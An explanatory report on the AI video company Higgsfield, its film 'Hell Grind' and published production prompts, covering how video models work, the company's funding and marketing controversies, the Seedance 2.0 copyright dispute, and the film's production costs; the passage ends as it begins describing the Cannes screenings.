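# Higgsfield Academy and the published prompts of the AI film "Hell Grind"

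## What was launched, and how AI video is made

Higgsfield Academy is a set of online lessons in making films with artificial intelligence. The company that runs it, Higgsfield, is a San Francisco startup whose customers describe a scene in writing and get back a few seconds of video. Higgsfield also makes its own films this way. The best known is "Hell Grind", a 95-minute fantasy. According to Screen Daily's summary, four street thieves botch a heist and open a portal to the underworld. Higgsfield showed the film in Cannes in May 2026, during the film festival.

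On 17 August 2026, the entertainment trade site TheWrap reported that Higgsfield had launched the academy that month and was letting the public read the prompts behind "Hell Grind". A prompt is the written instruction a person gives an AI model to produce an image or a clip. Patton (2026), in *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free*, wrote that the company wanted to educate the next generation of filmmakers and to have them use Cinema Studio, the part of its platform where people plan and generate films. Patton added that Higgsfield does not claim to be a film studio and regards its features as teaching tools.

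Higgsfield charges people to run the models, and anyone who wants to try a published prompt needs a model to run it on. Higgsfield therefore has a commercial reason to share the working papers of a new film, which would be odd for a studio.

Seven months earlier, though, the company's selling point had been that customers did not need to see prompts. *How Higgsfield turns simple ideas into cinematic social videos* (2026), OpenAI's profile of a business that buys its models, describes a system in which language models turned a request such as "make it dramatic" into technical directions for a video model. That suited marketers who wanted a quick advertisement from a product link, but someone directing a scene wants control over each shot and would find the directions worth studying.

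### The lessons and the project files

Higgsfield released the academy and the prompts separately, and they are useful to different people. Patton's article mistakenly credits the academy with releasing the prompts.

The first, the course of lessons, existed before August. On 20 July the Costa Rican site La Prensa Libre described an academy with certificates, a grant programme and a course by the "Hell Grind" team. (La Prensa Libre's *Higgsfield Academy* (2026) mistakes "Hell Grind" for the name of a collective of artists, so it is a weak source for details.) The company's log of product changes, Higgsfield's *What's new*, records that the academy was redesigned around interactive video lessons and the old courses were retired. In the new format, example prompts chosen by a teacher appear in the corner of the screen while the video plays, and the viewer can copy them. Watching is free, but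 the homework in a beginners' course added in October requires a paid subscription.

The second is the collection of material the crew used to build the film, which was public before TheWrap's article appeared. On 8 August the Chinese technology outlet Ifanr reported that Higgsfield had opened the complete production files of "Hell Grind" on a project page on its website. 爱范儿's *价值350万的“提示词”开源了，揭秘全球首部全AI生成的电影长片* (2026) gives a total of 115,451 assets there, each with its full prompt and the pictures the crew supplied with it. The article mentions the academy only in a picture caption, as something else the company offers.

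The "Hell Grind" project page has more than a hundred thousand items, in an order that suited a film crew rather than a beginner. Higgsfield advertises its October course for beginners, *Learn AI video from zero*, as seven lessons in about ninety minutes. Pupils use a model and settings already chosen for them. By October the platform also had a community page of "open projects" by other creators, which people could view without an account.

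### From a prompt to a clip

Understanding what those files are good for requires a rough idea of what a video model does with a prompt. In a 2026 talk, summarized on the website of the AI Engineer conference series, the researcher Sander Dieleman described the usual three-part design.

The first part is a compressor. Fifteen seconds of video at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second come to about a billion numbers, far too many to work on directly. Engineers therefore train two networks together, one to compress a video into a much smaller set of numbers (its "latents") and one to rebuild the video from them. Training adjusts both networks so that the rebuilt video matches the original more closely.

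The second part, the generator, works only on the compressed version. Most generators use diffusion, a method that The Peak explains in terms of static: the trainers add noise to a picture until nothing of it is visible, and the model learns to reverse the damage. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CaT-Movie*, a paper on generating films of many shots, give a common form of the training step. Take the latents Z of a real clip and some random noise ε, and mix them:

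Z_t = (1 − t)Z + tε

Here t runs from 0, the clean clip, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the text, and is trained to predict ε − Z, the difference between the noise and the clip. Once it can do this for every t, it can generate new clips. It starts from fresh noise at t = 1 and subtracts a small part of the predicted difference at each step, with the prompt guiding every prediction. The third part, the decoder, then turns the finished latents into video.

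Most current video generators run this process on a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. A transformer processes all parts of its input together, so the first and last seconds of a clip take shape at the same time and influence each other. This is why a face usually stays the same throughout a clip. It is also one reason clips are short. If the transformer compares every part with every other part, doubling the clip's length roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons.

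Seedance 2.0, the ByteDance model that generated most of "Hell Grind", makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with sound. Besides text, it accepts reference images, which show the model what a person, place or object looks like. *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) lists the limits on ByteDance's open platform as nine images, three video clips and three audio clips per request. Reference images are important because a written description fits many different faces. If the prompt only describes "a thin man of thirty with a scar and a red jacket", the model can generate a different man each time.

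Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt with the same references gives a different clip on each run, unless the software reuses the same noise through a stored number called a seed. A reader with the crew's published instructions would still have to run them many times and choose among the results, so 爱范儿's claim that a reader with enough Seedance credits could remake the film one to one is too strong.

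### Why each clip starts from nothing

The transformer has access only to the clip it is generating. For the next clip, the model starts again from noise and retains nothing of the previous scene. *EM-Vid* (Vandersanden, Gadelha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way of generating a given person or object: each call produces one video from fixed reference images, with no mechanism for drawing on earlier shots. A prompt that reads "the same man walks into the kitchen" is therefore useless by itself. The user has to describe the man and supply his picture again, and do the same for the kitchen if it has appeared before.

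Lu and colleagues tested how well AI video systems keep characters consistent across shots. They took 92 short stories from existing films, each six to twelve shots and at most a minute long, and had several systems generate them. An AI judge then checked whether a character who reappeared was still the same individual. Two models that generated every shot separately, from text alone, passed only 22 and 23 per cent of these checks, even though they had received a full written storyboard with descriptions of the characters.

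Two other systems in the test generated several shots in one pass. When a character returned within the same pass, the systems succeeded in 62 to 83 per cent of cases. When the character returned in the next pass, only a few seconds later in the story, the success rate fell to 28 per cent for one system and 30 per cent for the other, more because of the break between passes than the time elapsed.

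The paper's own system feeds frames from earlier clips back in as references, and it reached 65 per cent. On a smaller set of stories, the same system trained without references scored 29 per cent for characters, half the 58 per cent it scored with them. These were open models, smaller and weaker than the commercial ones, so the percentages do not apply to Seedance, although the cause of the problem does. A score of 65 per cent is still far below what an audience would accept in a cast, which suggests that reference images reduce the problem without removing it. ByteDance lists consistency among several subjects as a point on which *Seedance 2.0* could improve.

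Reference images can also carry over details the user doesn't want. In the same study, a system that reused earlier frames kept its characters fairly consistent, but it often copied the camera position along with the face, so a planned cut to a new angle showed the old view again.

Filmmakers use the word "consistency" for keeping faces, clothes, voices and rooms the same from one clip to the next. Much of the work in an AI film goes into this, and it begins before the first scene. In one of Higgsfield's guides, the user first builds a character sheet with front, side and back views. The platform then stores such pictures as an "Element", a saved character, place or object that the user calls up by typing @ and its name in a prompt. This saves a lot of uploading, but the model has no memory of the pictures. The software sends them again with every request.

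Some of these limits have loosened since the crew made "Hell Grind", though a single generation still falls far short of a feature film. Seedance 2.5, which came to the platform in the summer of 2026, makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 50 references. For Cinema Studio 4.0, Higgsfield's changelog gives 30 seconds per generation, but its sales page, *Cinema Studio 4.0*, advertises up to a minute.

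The film runs 95 minutes, or 5,700 seconds, so at 15 seconds a clip it would need 380 generations even if the editor used every second of every clip. A generation is one run of a model, whether or not anybody keeps the result. A shot is the stretch of picture between two cuts in the finished film. One generation can contain several shots, though many contribute none to the film.

In practice the number of attempts is much higher. According to Higgsfield's announcement of the trailer, published in The Philippine Herald as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, the first 25 minutes took 16,181 video generations for 253 finished shots. That is about 64 attempts for each shot kept, with an average shot length of about six seconds. Higgsfield had a reason to stress the labour involved, but the pattern is not unique to the company. Dean (2026), in *A director generated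 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reports on "Catacombs", a short that the director Kévin Mendiboure made alone in 242 hours.

### What Higgsfield sells

Another company built the model that generated most of Higgsfield's film, and much of what Higgsfield sells comes from other companies. Subscribers can choose between video models such as Seedance, the Chinese model Kling and Google's Gemini Omni Flash, and between image models such as Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image. According to a guide on Higgsfield's site, there are more than 35 models in total.

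Higgsfield's own models are mainly a family called Soul, which makes still pictures. According to 爱范儿, the "Hell Grind" crew used Seedance 2.0 to make most of the video and dialogue, used Higgsfield's Soul Cinema to make the characters and settings, and corrected images with models from Google, ByteDance and OpenAI.

In an interview with the research firm Sacra, Higgsfield co-founder Alex Mashrabov explained why customers would go through a middleman. Asplund, in *Alex Mashrabov, CEO of Higgsfield, on orchestrating AI video models*, asked him how Higgsfield differed from marketplaces such as fal.ai, which give software developers access to hundreds of models. Mashrabov replied that Higgsfield handles the whole process, which includes training existing models further, writing prompts automatically and selecting a model for the job. He said customers choose the company for its workflows, and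 many of them do not care which model it uses.

Alongside the models, Higgsfield offers many tools that filmmakers would otherwise have to find elsewhere, including relighting, colour grading, upscaling, shared projects for teams, and plugins for editing programs such as Premiere Pro and DaVinci Resolve. But it still depends on the companies that supply the models. In its log, Higgsfield repeatedly reported over the summer and autumn of 2026 that generations on Seedance or Kling were failing because of a fault at the provider. It could not offer one version of Seedance 2.5 in the United States because the provider does not supply the model there.

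Customers subscribe to a plan that includes a monthly allowance of credits, the prepaid units spent on each run of a model. The price of a run depends on the model, the length and the resolution. Subscribers on the larger plans can also buy unlimited use of a particular model for one, seven or fourteen days. During the outages Higgsfield refunded the credits for runs that failed. The refunds didn't cover runs that finished but had a flaw, such as the wrong face on the hero, and at dozens of attempts per shot such runs make up most of the bill. In the autumn the company added a cheaper draft mode for Seedance 2.5, which lets users generate rough versions at low resolution and pay for a full-quality render of only the one they want to keep.

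## Higgsfield's growth and the complaints against it, 2023 to early 2026

Higgsfield began with a phone app and its own video model. Alex Mashrabov, who had led AI work at Snapchat, founded the company in 2023 with Yerzat Dulat. In April 2024 it announced $8 million from investors led by Menlo Ventures, along with Diffuse, an app that turned a single selfie into a realistic video character. It offered Diffuse first in India, South Africa, the Philippines, Canada and Central Asia.

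Higgsfield's rapid growth came from a different business, a browser platform that it opened in March 2025 and that relies largely on other firms' models. The following January, Hu (2026) reported in the Reuters article *AI video startup Higgsfield hits $1.3 billion valuation with latest funding* that social media marketers accounted for about 85 per cent of the platform's use, so filmmakers were a small minority of the customers only a few months before "Hell Grind".

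Investors put $50 million into Higgsfield in September 2025, according to Sacra, and another $80 million in January 2026 at a valuation above $1.3 billion. They invested because the company was growing quickly. Jeff Herbst, a board member whose firm led the September round, told Hu that Higgsfield went from nothing to about $10 million in yearly revenue within weeks.

Nearly all the published revenue figures are run rates, which project a year's income from current sales and don't account for later cancellations. For example, $17 million in one month gives a run rate of about $200 million. Some figures come from Higgsfield, and others are estimates in Sacra's *Higgsfield at $230M ARR* (2026). The highest figure from this period appears in TBPN Digest's *Higgsfield accused of fake AI demos, racist deepfakes, and copyright violations* (2026), a written summary of a technology talk show.

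| Date | Annualised revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $11 million | Sacra |
| November 2025 | $100 million | Sacra |
| Mid-January 2026 | $200 million | Higgsfield, as reported by Hu |
| January 2026 | $230 million | Sacra, an estimate |
| Early February 2026 | $300 million | Higgsfield, as reported by TBPN Digest |

Sources disagree about how quickly Higgsfield's revenue doubled from $100 million to $200 million. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it took two months, and TBPN Digest reported two weeks. Sacra's date for the first $100 million fits the longer period. The company had a very small staff for the amount of business it did. It had nearly 70 employees in January, and Sacra counted 15 million accounts on the platform.

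### Paid posts and the suspended X account

Higgsfield spent heavily on getting people to post about it. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the company offered creators from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a post, which led to thousands of promotional videos in a short time. Higgsfield then started Higgsfield Earn, which paid users according to the attention their clips attracted.

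Some participants posted screenshots showing they had earned pennies, or nothing. Others said the company had paid them for every job. Mashrabov answered that Earn had distributed over $800,000 to more than 10,000 creators in three weeks, an average of roughly $80 each. The screenshots and his total could both be accurate, because a scheme that bases pay on attention can pay a few people well and most people almost nothing.

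The company also angered visual effects artists by claiming, in a post it later deleted, that its AI had already replaced dozens of them.

Around 9 February 2026, X suspended Higgsfield's main account, which had almost 200,000 followers. *Higgsfield AI's X account has been closed* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) reported on 10 February that neither side had given a reason. No Film School's *Higgsfield AI Gets Its X Account Suspended* reported that the page showed only X's standard notice about accounts that break its rules. Mashrabov said X had not explained the decision to Higgsfield either.

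PiunikaWeb suspected that the suspension came from X treating the flood of paid posts as platform manipulation, while TBPN Digest thought the volume of rule-breaking material was the more likely cause. Both explanations are guesses, and the suspension is not evidence that X had investigated and upheld any particular complaint.

Mashrabov responded with a long message on his personal account. He wrote that "we have made mistakes", that the company's internal processes and public communications had not always kept up with its values, and that some of its public statements had put its support for creators in doubt. He promised that the company would be more disciplined.

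The admission is real but very general. Mashrabov did not mention stock footage, celebrities' faces or billing, so customers with complaints about these could not tell whether he was conceding them. By April, Higgsfield (2026) was citing the message on a page called *Can I trust Higgsfield AI?* as part of the public record that should help people decide. His promise to improve is weak evidence that the company has improved, particularly when Higgsfield itself is citing it.

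### The Forbes investigation

On 12 February Forbes published an investigation of the company's marketing. According to TBPN Digest's summary, it made three main findings. Higgsfield had given influencers a media kit for their posts that presented stock footage as AI output. It had shared fake videos of public figures without their consent, including the actors Sydney Sweeney and Zendaya and President Trump. It had also distributed racist videos featuring characters such as Shrek and Mickey Mouse through shared Google Drive folders.

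The stock footage complaint is the best established of these, because the company did not deny it. Its chief strategy officer, a co-founder, told Forbes that an employee had put the misleading kit together to develop ideas and that the company had sent it to creators by accident. Users had made similar accusations online. No Film School reported that some of them also accused Higgsfield of taking creators' work and presenting it as its own AI output, but that charge rests on the accusers' word.

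Speaking about the offensive material, the same executive told Forbes, "We fully admit that we push the envelope," and explained that Higgsfield had learned from X that controversial content gets attention. His comments make it harder to treat the videos as an isolated lapse. However, he did not admit that anyone in charge had approved the racist clips, and he blamed the policy breaches on broken processes. That explanation is believable with so few employees and so many paid creators, but a company that rewards controversy should expect creators to produce controversial content.

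TBPN Digest went further than the findings it summarised. It called the stock footage fraud and the celebrity videos copyright infringement, and it expected Disney to take legal action over its characters. Those are a commentator's opinions and a forecast. (A person's face is also not something copyright normally protects. Complaints about unauthorised likenesses usually rest on other laws.)

Tamila Olzhbaekova wrote in The Times of Central Asia that the allegations might complicate Higgsfield's relations with partners, regulators and investors. Investors still put in $400 million in August at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Higgsfield raised $400mn at $5.4bn, four times its January valuation*.

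The media kit is also a reason to examine the production files of "Hell Grind". Anyone can put a stock clip in a folder and call it AI-generated, but faking a clip takes considerably more work when strangers can inspect the prompt and reference images and try them out.

### "Unlimited" plans and refunds

The complaints about money are less sensational but probably matter more to someone considering the academy's courses. No Film School highlighted complaints that plans sold as "unlimited" had limits and that generations cost more through Higgsfield than through separate subscriptions to each model. Higgsfield (2026) has itself published a longer list, including unexpected annual charges, difficulty cancelling and sudden account bans, on a page titled *Why Is Higgsfield Called Shady?*. Listing these complaints does not mean the company agrees with them.

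According to a summary by MindStudio, a software company that sells its own AI products, the terms of service that Higgsfield revised at the end of July 2025 put generations on an unlimited plan into a separate, slower queue. Higgsfield also reserved the right to slow down any use it considered excessive. The users therefore had a point in objecting to the word "unlimited". The evidence on whether Higgsfield actually slowed down particular customers comes mostly from the customers themselves.

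Higgsfield gave refunds only to customers who asked within seven days and had not used their account, and it kept a 6 per cent fee. It did not refund automatic renewals, so somebody on an annual plan who forgot to cancel would lose a whole year's payment. This may account for some of the anger about unexpected charges.

Monthly credits expired at the end of each billing period, and extra packs expired 90 days after purchase. MindStudio did not consider any of these terms unusual by itself for subscription software. The terms suit a marketer who makes a few advertisements every week better than a filmmaker, who may spend a month on the script and then need thousands of generations at once.

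Whether Higgsfield is overpriced is harder to judge, because it depends on which models a customer uses and how many subscriptions the platform replaces. Individual posts also do not show how common any of these problems were among the 300,000 paying users Higgsfield claimed in February.

### The studios' complaint against Seedance 2.0

In the same week, Hollywood turned against Seedance 2.0, the model that would generate most of "Hell Grind". ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had just launched it. On 11 February the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and said he had made it with a two-line prompt. The clip went viral and, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), alarmed Hollywood.

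The next day the Motion Picture Association (2026), the trade body of the major American studios, published a statement by its chairman, Charles Rivkin. He accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" within a single day, and of launching the service without meaningful safeguards. He demanded that the company stop immediately.

Disney took the first formal step. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk (2026), which advises businesses on intellectual property, Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter about videos with recognisable elements of Marvel and Star Wars. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards, but it did not say how.

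That did not satisfy the studios. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter, the first it had sent to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) reports that the association blamed the technology in its letter, because ByteDance had trained the model on the studios' films without permission and then released it without protections. This argument was aimed at an obvious defence, that users commit the infringement by asking for Spider-Man. Davies, in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, quotes the association as calling the infringement a "feature, not a bug".

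This argument contains two complaints, which affect a film like "Hell Grind" differently. In the first, the studio objects to a model's output, such as a clip showing a recognisable Marvel hero. ByteDance can reduce this problem by blocking certain prompts or checking the finished video, and filmmakers can largely avoid it by inventing their own characters.

The other complaint alleges that ByteDance copied the studios' films to train the model. Any such copying happened before customers used the model, so filtering its output can't undo it. The allegation is against ByteDance, not its customers, but it raises doubts about every clip the model makes, however original the story. Higgsfield's crew worked with Seedance 2.0 between its launch in February and the Cannes showing in May, when neither complaint had been resolved.

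On 17 March two members of the US Senate's judiciary committee, the Democrat Peter Welch and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, also wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, urging him to shut down Seedance 2.0 (Senator Peter Welch's office, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026). ByteDance instead released a successor, Seedance 2.5.

On 17 August, the day TheWrap reported the academy's launch, the association and ByteDance signed an agreement to strengthen copyright safeguards on Seedance and on ByteDance's image model, Seedream. ByteDance said the newer versions already had stronger protections, and both sides agreed to keep working on them, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard, *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

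The agreement, a memorandum of understanding, deals with the first complaint much more than the second. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* says that it is voluntary and is not a licence, so the studios are apparently not being paid for whatever the models learned from their films. The article calls it "a truce, not a settlement" and suggests that the studios accepted so little because a lawsuit against a company based largely beyond the reach of American courts might have failed. The agreement leaves open whether ByteDance was entitled to train Seedance as it did.

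The effect on Higgsfield's customers depends on where ByteDance adds the safeguards. VideoAge International lists TikTok, its American joint venture, the editing app CapCut and the video service Dreamina among the services that offer the models the agreement covers. Higgsfield is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive. If ByteDance builds the safeguards into the model or its developer service, they will also apply on Higgsfield, and a published prompt that worked on Seedance 2.0 in the spring could be blocked by a filter on a later version.

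## How Hell Grind was made and what it cost, spring 2026

The heroes of "Hell Grind", Roco, Lulu, Jax and Rein, are skateboarding orphans who live by stealing, according to Российская газета's *В Москве состоялся показ фильма из Канн, полностью созданного нейросетью* (2026), a report on a Moscow screening. While robbing a museum, Roco sets off an ancient artefact that sends Lulu through a portal to the underworld. The friends also gain supernatural powers. The search for Lulu leads through a Tibetan temple and feudal Japan, and Roco becomes less and less recognisable. The story suits the method because generating a temple with a video model costs no more than generating a kitchen.

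The director, Aitore Zholdaskali, was already known for the Kazakh horror film "Auru", according to El.kz's *Director of "Auru" presents AI-generated horror film at Cannes*. The Rotterdam festival had selected another of his films, "Sicko", for its Bright Future programme. In Higgsfield's announcement of the trailer, he said it had taken him ten years to get to his first conventional feature, starting with weddings and music videos. He had also directed "Arena Zero", which BriefGlance's *Higgsfield Launches Crowdsourced AI TV Series, Disrupting Traditional Content Development* lists as Higgsfield's first AI-generated series. His co-writer, Adilkhan Yerzhanov, had shown "The Gentle Indifference of the World" in Un Certain Regard, part of the official programme at Cannes, in 2018.

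Higgsfield said the crew had 15 directors, cinematographers and editors. Screen Daily reported that most of them worked together in Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city, and a few joined remotely. The directors included Zholdaskali and, according to Российская газета, Adilet Abish, Severian Chichua, Mikhail Kumarov and Yergazy Begilikov. CentralasianLIGHT's *Kazakh Startups Presented First Full-Length Film Created by AI at Cannes* (2026) describes a team of ten who chose clips, edited and worked on the sound, so it may have left out part of the crew.

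### From a series episode to a feature

The film began as a series. El.kz reports that a 22-minute first episode appeared on YouTube a month before Cannes under the title "World's First AI Series". According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, the film's first 25 minutes were originally meant for that series. The episode and the film's opening are probably much the same material.

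Higgsfield then filmed a production diary about the feature, which it still called "Episode 2". In the video's description, the company promised an 80-minute film in less than a month, with 15 people and 10 million credits.

Accounts of how the script was written conflict. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the filmmakers had developed the idea and the script over several years, and the company's head of communications, Dinara Mamleyeva, called the script fundamentally human-driven. In Westfield's *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026), a report from a New York screening, Mashrabov said AI had written only a few short filler moments, which he thought worked noticeably less well.

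The diary suggests a larger role for AI. According to its description, which linked to the files, the diary showed "how we wrote the script with a custom screenwriting skill". (A skill is a set of instructions that a language model loads for one kind of job.) *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*, Video Highlight's summary of the episode, reports that the crew finalised the script in three days with a system called "Claw", probably a mishearing of Anthropic's model Claude.

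These accounts are compatible if the story was years old and the crew used the tool to turn it into a finished screenplay. Even then, the crew would have used it for more than a few filler moments. The diary is probably the better evidence on this point, because Higgsfield made it during production to show how the work was done.

The fullest description of how the directors worked covers the first episode. The filmmaker and newsletter writer pjace interviewed two of the episode's five directors in *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*. The five had divided the script into sections so that each could work alone, and they used AI to write a small app for sharing designs and references.

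Next they made the assets, which Higgsfield's platform stores as Elements. For the museum, they generated one master picture in Soul Cinema. They used Google's Nano Banana Pro to redraw it from five angles, then joined the results into a collage as a reference for Seedance. They needed three versions of the building: intact, wrecked by the battle, and dark for the climax.

When the characters' positions mattered, the crew built rough models of the sets in the 3D program Blender and added a coloured shape for each character, pink for Lulu and brown for the monster. Claude helped turn these layouts into prompts. After generating the clips, each director assembled a section and sent it to a lead editor. The crew then matched the colours in DaVinci Resolve and added grain and glow to make the pictures look less digital.

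The feature relied on much the same models. Seedance 2.0 generated the dialogue too, so the film had no actors, even for the voices. Soul Cast, another Higgsfield model, helped create the characters. According to 爱范儿, the team edited images with Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 4.5 and GPT Image 2, although Higgsfield's diary describes the role of GPT Image 2 more broadly, as "character work".

In its announcement, Higgsfield credited only Seedance and the two Soul models and described the film as created "end-to-end on Higgsfield". That description is overstated if the feature also went through Blender and DaVinci Resolve, as the first episode did.

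### What the 14 days cover

Higgsfield's announcement gave a "14-day generation window", which many later accounts presented as the time it took to make the whole film. El.kz wrote that the team created it in just 14 days, and an executive at one of Higgsfield's suppliers said the same in an interview.

According to a more precise account in 爱范儿, the crew finished the preparatory assets, spent 14 days generating the material, and then moved on to editing, repairs, colour and sound. The 14 days therefore exclude writing, design and post-production.

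They probably also exclude the opening. The 22-minute first episode was on YouTube about a month before Cannes, and the diary about the feature treats it as finished work. If the feature reused it, the crew had to generate roughly 70 new minutes in the two weeks, not 95. The reporter for Российская газета found 14 days hard to believe and mentioned the filmmakers' explanation that some fragments had already been on YouTube.

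The pace was still very fast. According to Video Highlight, the crew split into teams under individual directors, and each team aimed for two and a half minutes of usable footage a day. The diary's description mentions six directors. Six teams meeting that target would have produced 80 minutes in less than six days, so the plan seems to have left plenty of time for teams to fall short (unless Video Highlight's summary misstates the target). CentralasianLIGHT reports that production took less than three weeks, which may include some finishing work.

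pjace admired the workflow but objected to "made this in a few days" as a way of promoting it. A major studio had just asked his own company for an advertisement in a few days, and he blamed stories like this one for the expectation.

### How many attempts the film took

Higgsfield's ratio of about 64 generations to each finished shot covers only the first 25 minutes of the film, which took 16,181 generations for 253 shots. The company's announcement doesn't give these counts for the whole film. At the same rate, all 95 minutes would have taken roughly 61,500 generations for about 960 shots.

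This assumes that the crew worked the same way throughout. By the time they made the rest, they had more experience and many finished assets, which should have reduced the number of attempts. But a deadline and a large supply of credits also gave them good reason to generate many versions and choose among them later.

A supplier's figure suggests that the second effect was stronger. Josh Liss, who handles media and entertainment customers at the computing company Nebius, said in an interview published as The AI Summit London's *From Script to Screen* (2026) that the crew made 100,000 video generations of about 15 seconds each over the two weeks. That is well above the scaled estimate, and the gap is wider if the opening already existed. If the crew made 70 new minutes with shots of the same average length, they made about 140 attempts per shot.

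Liss was promoting his company's part in the film, and 100,000 is a suspiciously round number, but it is physically possible. For 15 people, it works out to about 480 generations per person per day, which one person could watch once through in two hours.

Creative Bloq reported that Kumarov, one of the directors, said in Higgsfield's behind-the-scenes video that the future is one person making a whole film. Based on Liss's numbers, watching the clips once would take one person more than ten 40-hour weeks.

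Westfield reports a much lower total of around 100 hours of generated material. Someone may have calculated this figure by multiplying 95 minutes by 64, which gives 101 hours. If so, the calculation is wrong, because the 64-to-1 ratio compares the number of clips with the number of shots, and a 15-second clip is more than twice as long as the average shot in the opening. At 15 seconds each, the 16,181 generations for the first 25 minutes alone would come to 67 hours, and Liss's 100,000 would come to 417.

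The 64 to 1 ratio may overstate how often generations failed. King of Computer Media's *Behind the Scenes of Hell Grind, the First AI Feature Film* (2026) treats it as a failure rate, with 63 bad clips for every good one, and attributes the rejections to wrong eye contact, stiff faces and continuity errors. But the directors who spoke to pjace said they picked the best three or four cuts from every 20 generations. At that rate, 16,181 generations would have produced at least 2,400 usable cuts, nearly ten times as many as the finished opening contains. Either the directors were recalling their more productive days, or the crew discarded many usable cuts, as editors of conventional films do. The total may also include tests and abandoned scenes.

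Shots varied widely around the average. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the technology's limits were most visible in complex scenes with several characters. "There is definitely a feeling of a slot machine," he said. Some shots still needed hundreds of attempts to get the characters' positions, the space and the action right.

If one shot in ten took 300 attempts, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 38 to give an overall average of 64. A filmmaker could reasonably expect a lower ratio than Higgsfield's for a film of two people talking in a room, and should expect a higher one for a battle.

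### The $400,000 for computing

Higgsfield said the film cost under $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. That is under $5,300 per finished minute of the 95-minute film. The cost per generation is less certain because the counts of generations differ.

| Basis | Generations | Computing cost | Cost per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 minutes scaled up to 95 (an estimate) | 61,500 | $400,000 | $6.50 |
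| Liss's count for the two weeks | 100,000 | $400,000 | $4.00 |
| First 25 minutes only, with the cost given by King of Computer Media | 16,181 | $69,000 | $4.26 |

King of Computer Media doesn't explain where its $69,000 comes from, so the last row is weak evidence, though it supports the same conclusion as Liss's count. If each generation cost $4.26 throughout, $400,000 would have paid for about 94,000 generations. The estimate of $6.50 is therefore probably too high, and the crew probably made more attempts per minute after the opening than during it. All three prices are slightly too high if the computing budget also covered still pictures.

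The cost totals are rough. When the trailer came out, JoBlo's *The explosive trailer for Hell Grind presents the first sci-fi heist film* gave the running time as 80 minutes and the cost as under $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. Higgsfield's announcement of the 95-minute version gave the same costs, although the film was nearly a fifth longer.

Because Higgsfield was using its own platform, it is also unclear whether the $400,000 is what it paid its suppliers or what a customer would have paid for the same credits. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* took the budget to reflect what the generations "cost (or would cost)" on Higgsfield. If the crew used all 10 million credits mentioned in the diary, $400,000 comes to 4 cents a credit.

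If the announced figure is the price a customer would pay, Higgsfield itself spent less, and an outsider making a similar film could expect a similar bill. If it is what Higgsfield paid its suppliers, an outsider would probably pay more, because Higgsfield has to make a profit on each run.

### The comparison with a $50 million film

Mashrabov is the source of the claim that a conventional version would have cost $50 million. Liss repeated it in his interview, and Российская газета and El.kz printed it without saying whose estimate it was, which makes it look better supported than it is. Higgsfield did not break down the figure or name a comparable film in its announcement.

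The only other estimate comes from Chuck Russell, the director of "The Mask", who appeared in the production diary. According to Video Highlight, he thought similar content would cost at least $5 million to make by traditional means, because of the cast and crew. He may have meant only the 22-minute episode. At the same rate per minute, the whole film would cost about $22 million. If he meant the feature, his minimum is a tenth of Mashrabov's figure. Russell is not disinterested either, because his company, Neumorphic AI, has a partnership with Higgsfield.

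Mashrabov's comparison assumes that a producer would film this script as it stands, with actors, sets and effects on the same scale, and that the two films would be equally good. But few producers would have offered $50 million to a director at Zholdaskali's stage of his career. He would more likely have made a cheaper film with fewer monsters, or no film. Mashrabov made a better argument when he told Screen Daily that AI could remove a budget constraint that holds back tens of thousands of creative professionals. That argument requires only that the film cost $500,000 and that its makers could not have raised the money for a conventional version.

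Liss also compared production times. He set two weeks against a minimum of two years "from script to screen" and concluded that the film took about a fiftieth of the time. But his two weeks cover only the generation of clips, rather than a whole production. About a month passed between the release of the first episode and the Cannes screening, and that doesn't include the work on that episode or the script.

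The budgets may not cover the same things either. After paying for computing, Higgsfield had about $100,000 left. If all of that went to wages, 15 people would have received an average of about $6,700 each, which could be reasonable pay for a month's work in Almaty. But CentralasianLIGHT reports that post-production was also one of the main expenses, which would have left less for wages.

The $100,000 probably didn't also pay for several years of script development, or for building the Soul models and the platform. Some of the crew were Higgsfield's own creative staff, according to Westfield, and the company may have counted their salaries elsewhere. Liss said Nebius's machine learning engineers also helped, but he didn't say what their time cost.

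## The Cannes screenings and the reviews, May to July 2026

Higgsfield unveiled the trailer for "Hell Grind" on Saturday 16 May, at a private industry event on the Vieux Port in Cannes. Screen Daily reported that the full premiere would follow on 21 May at the Cinema Olympia, also in Cannes. Both dates fell during the Cannes Film Festival, and much of the early coverage was about whether the film was part of it.

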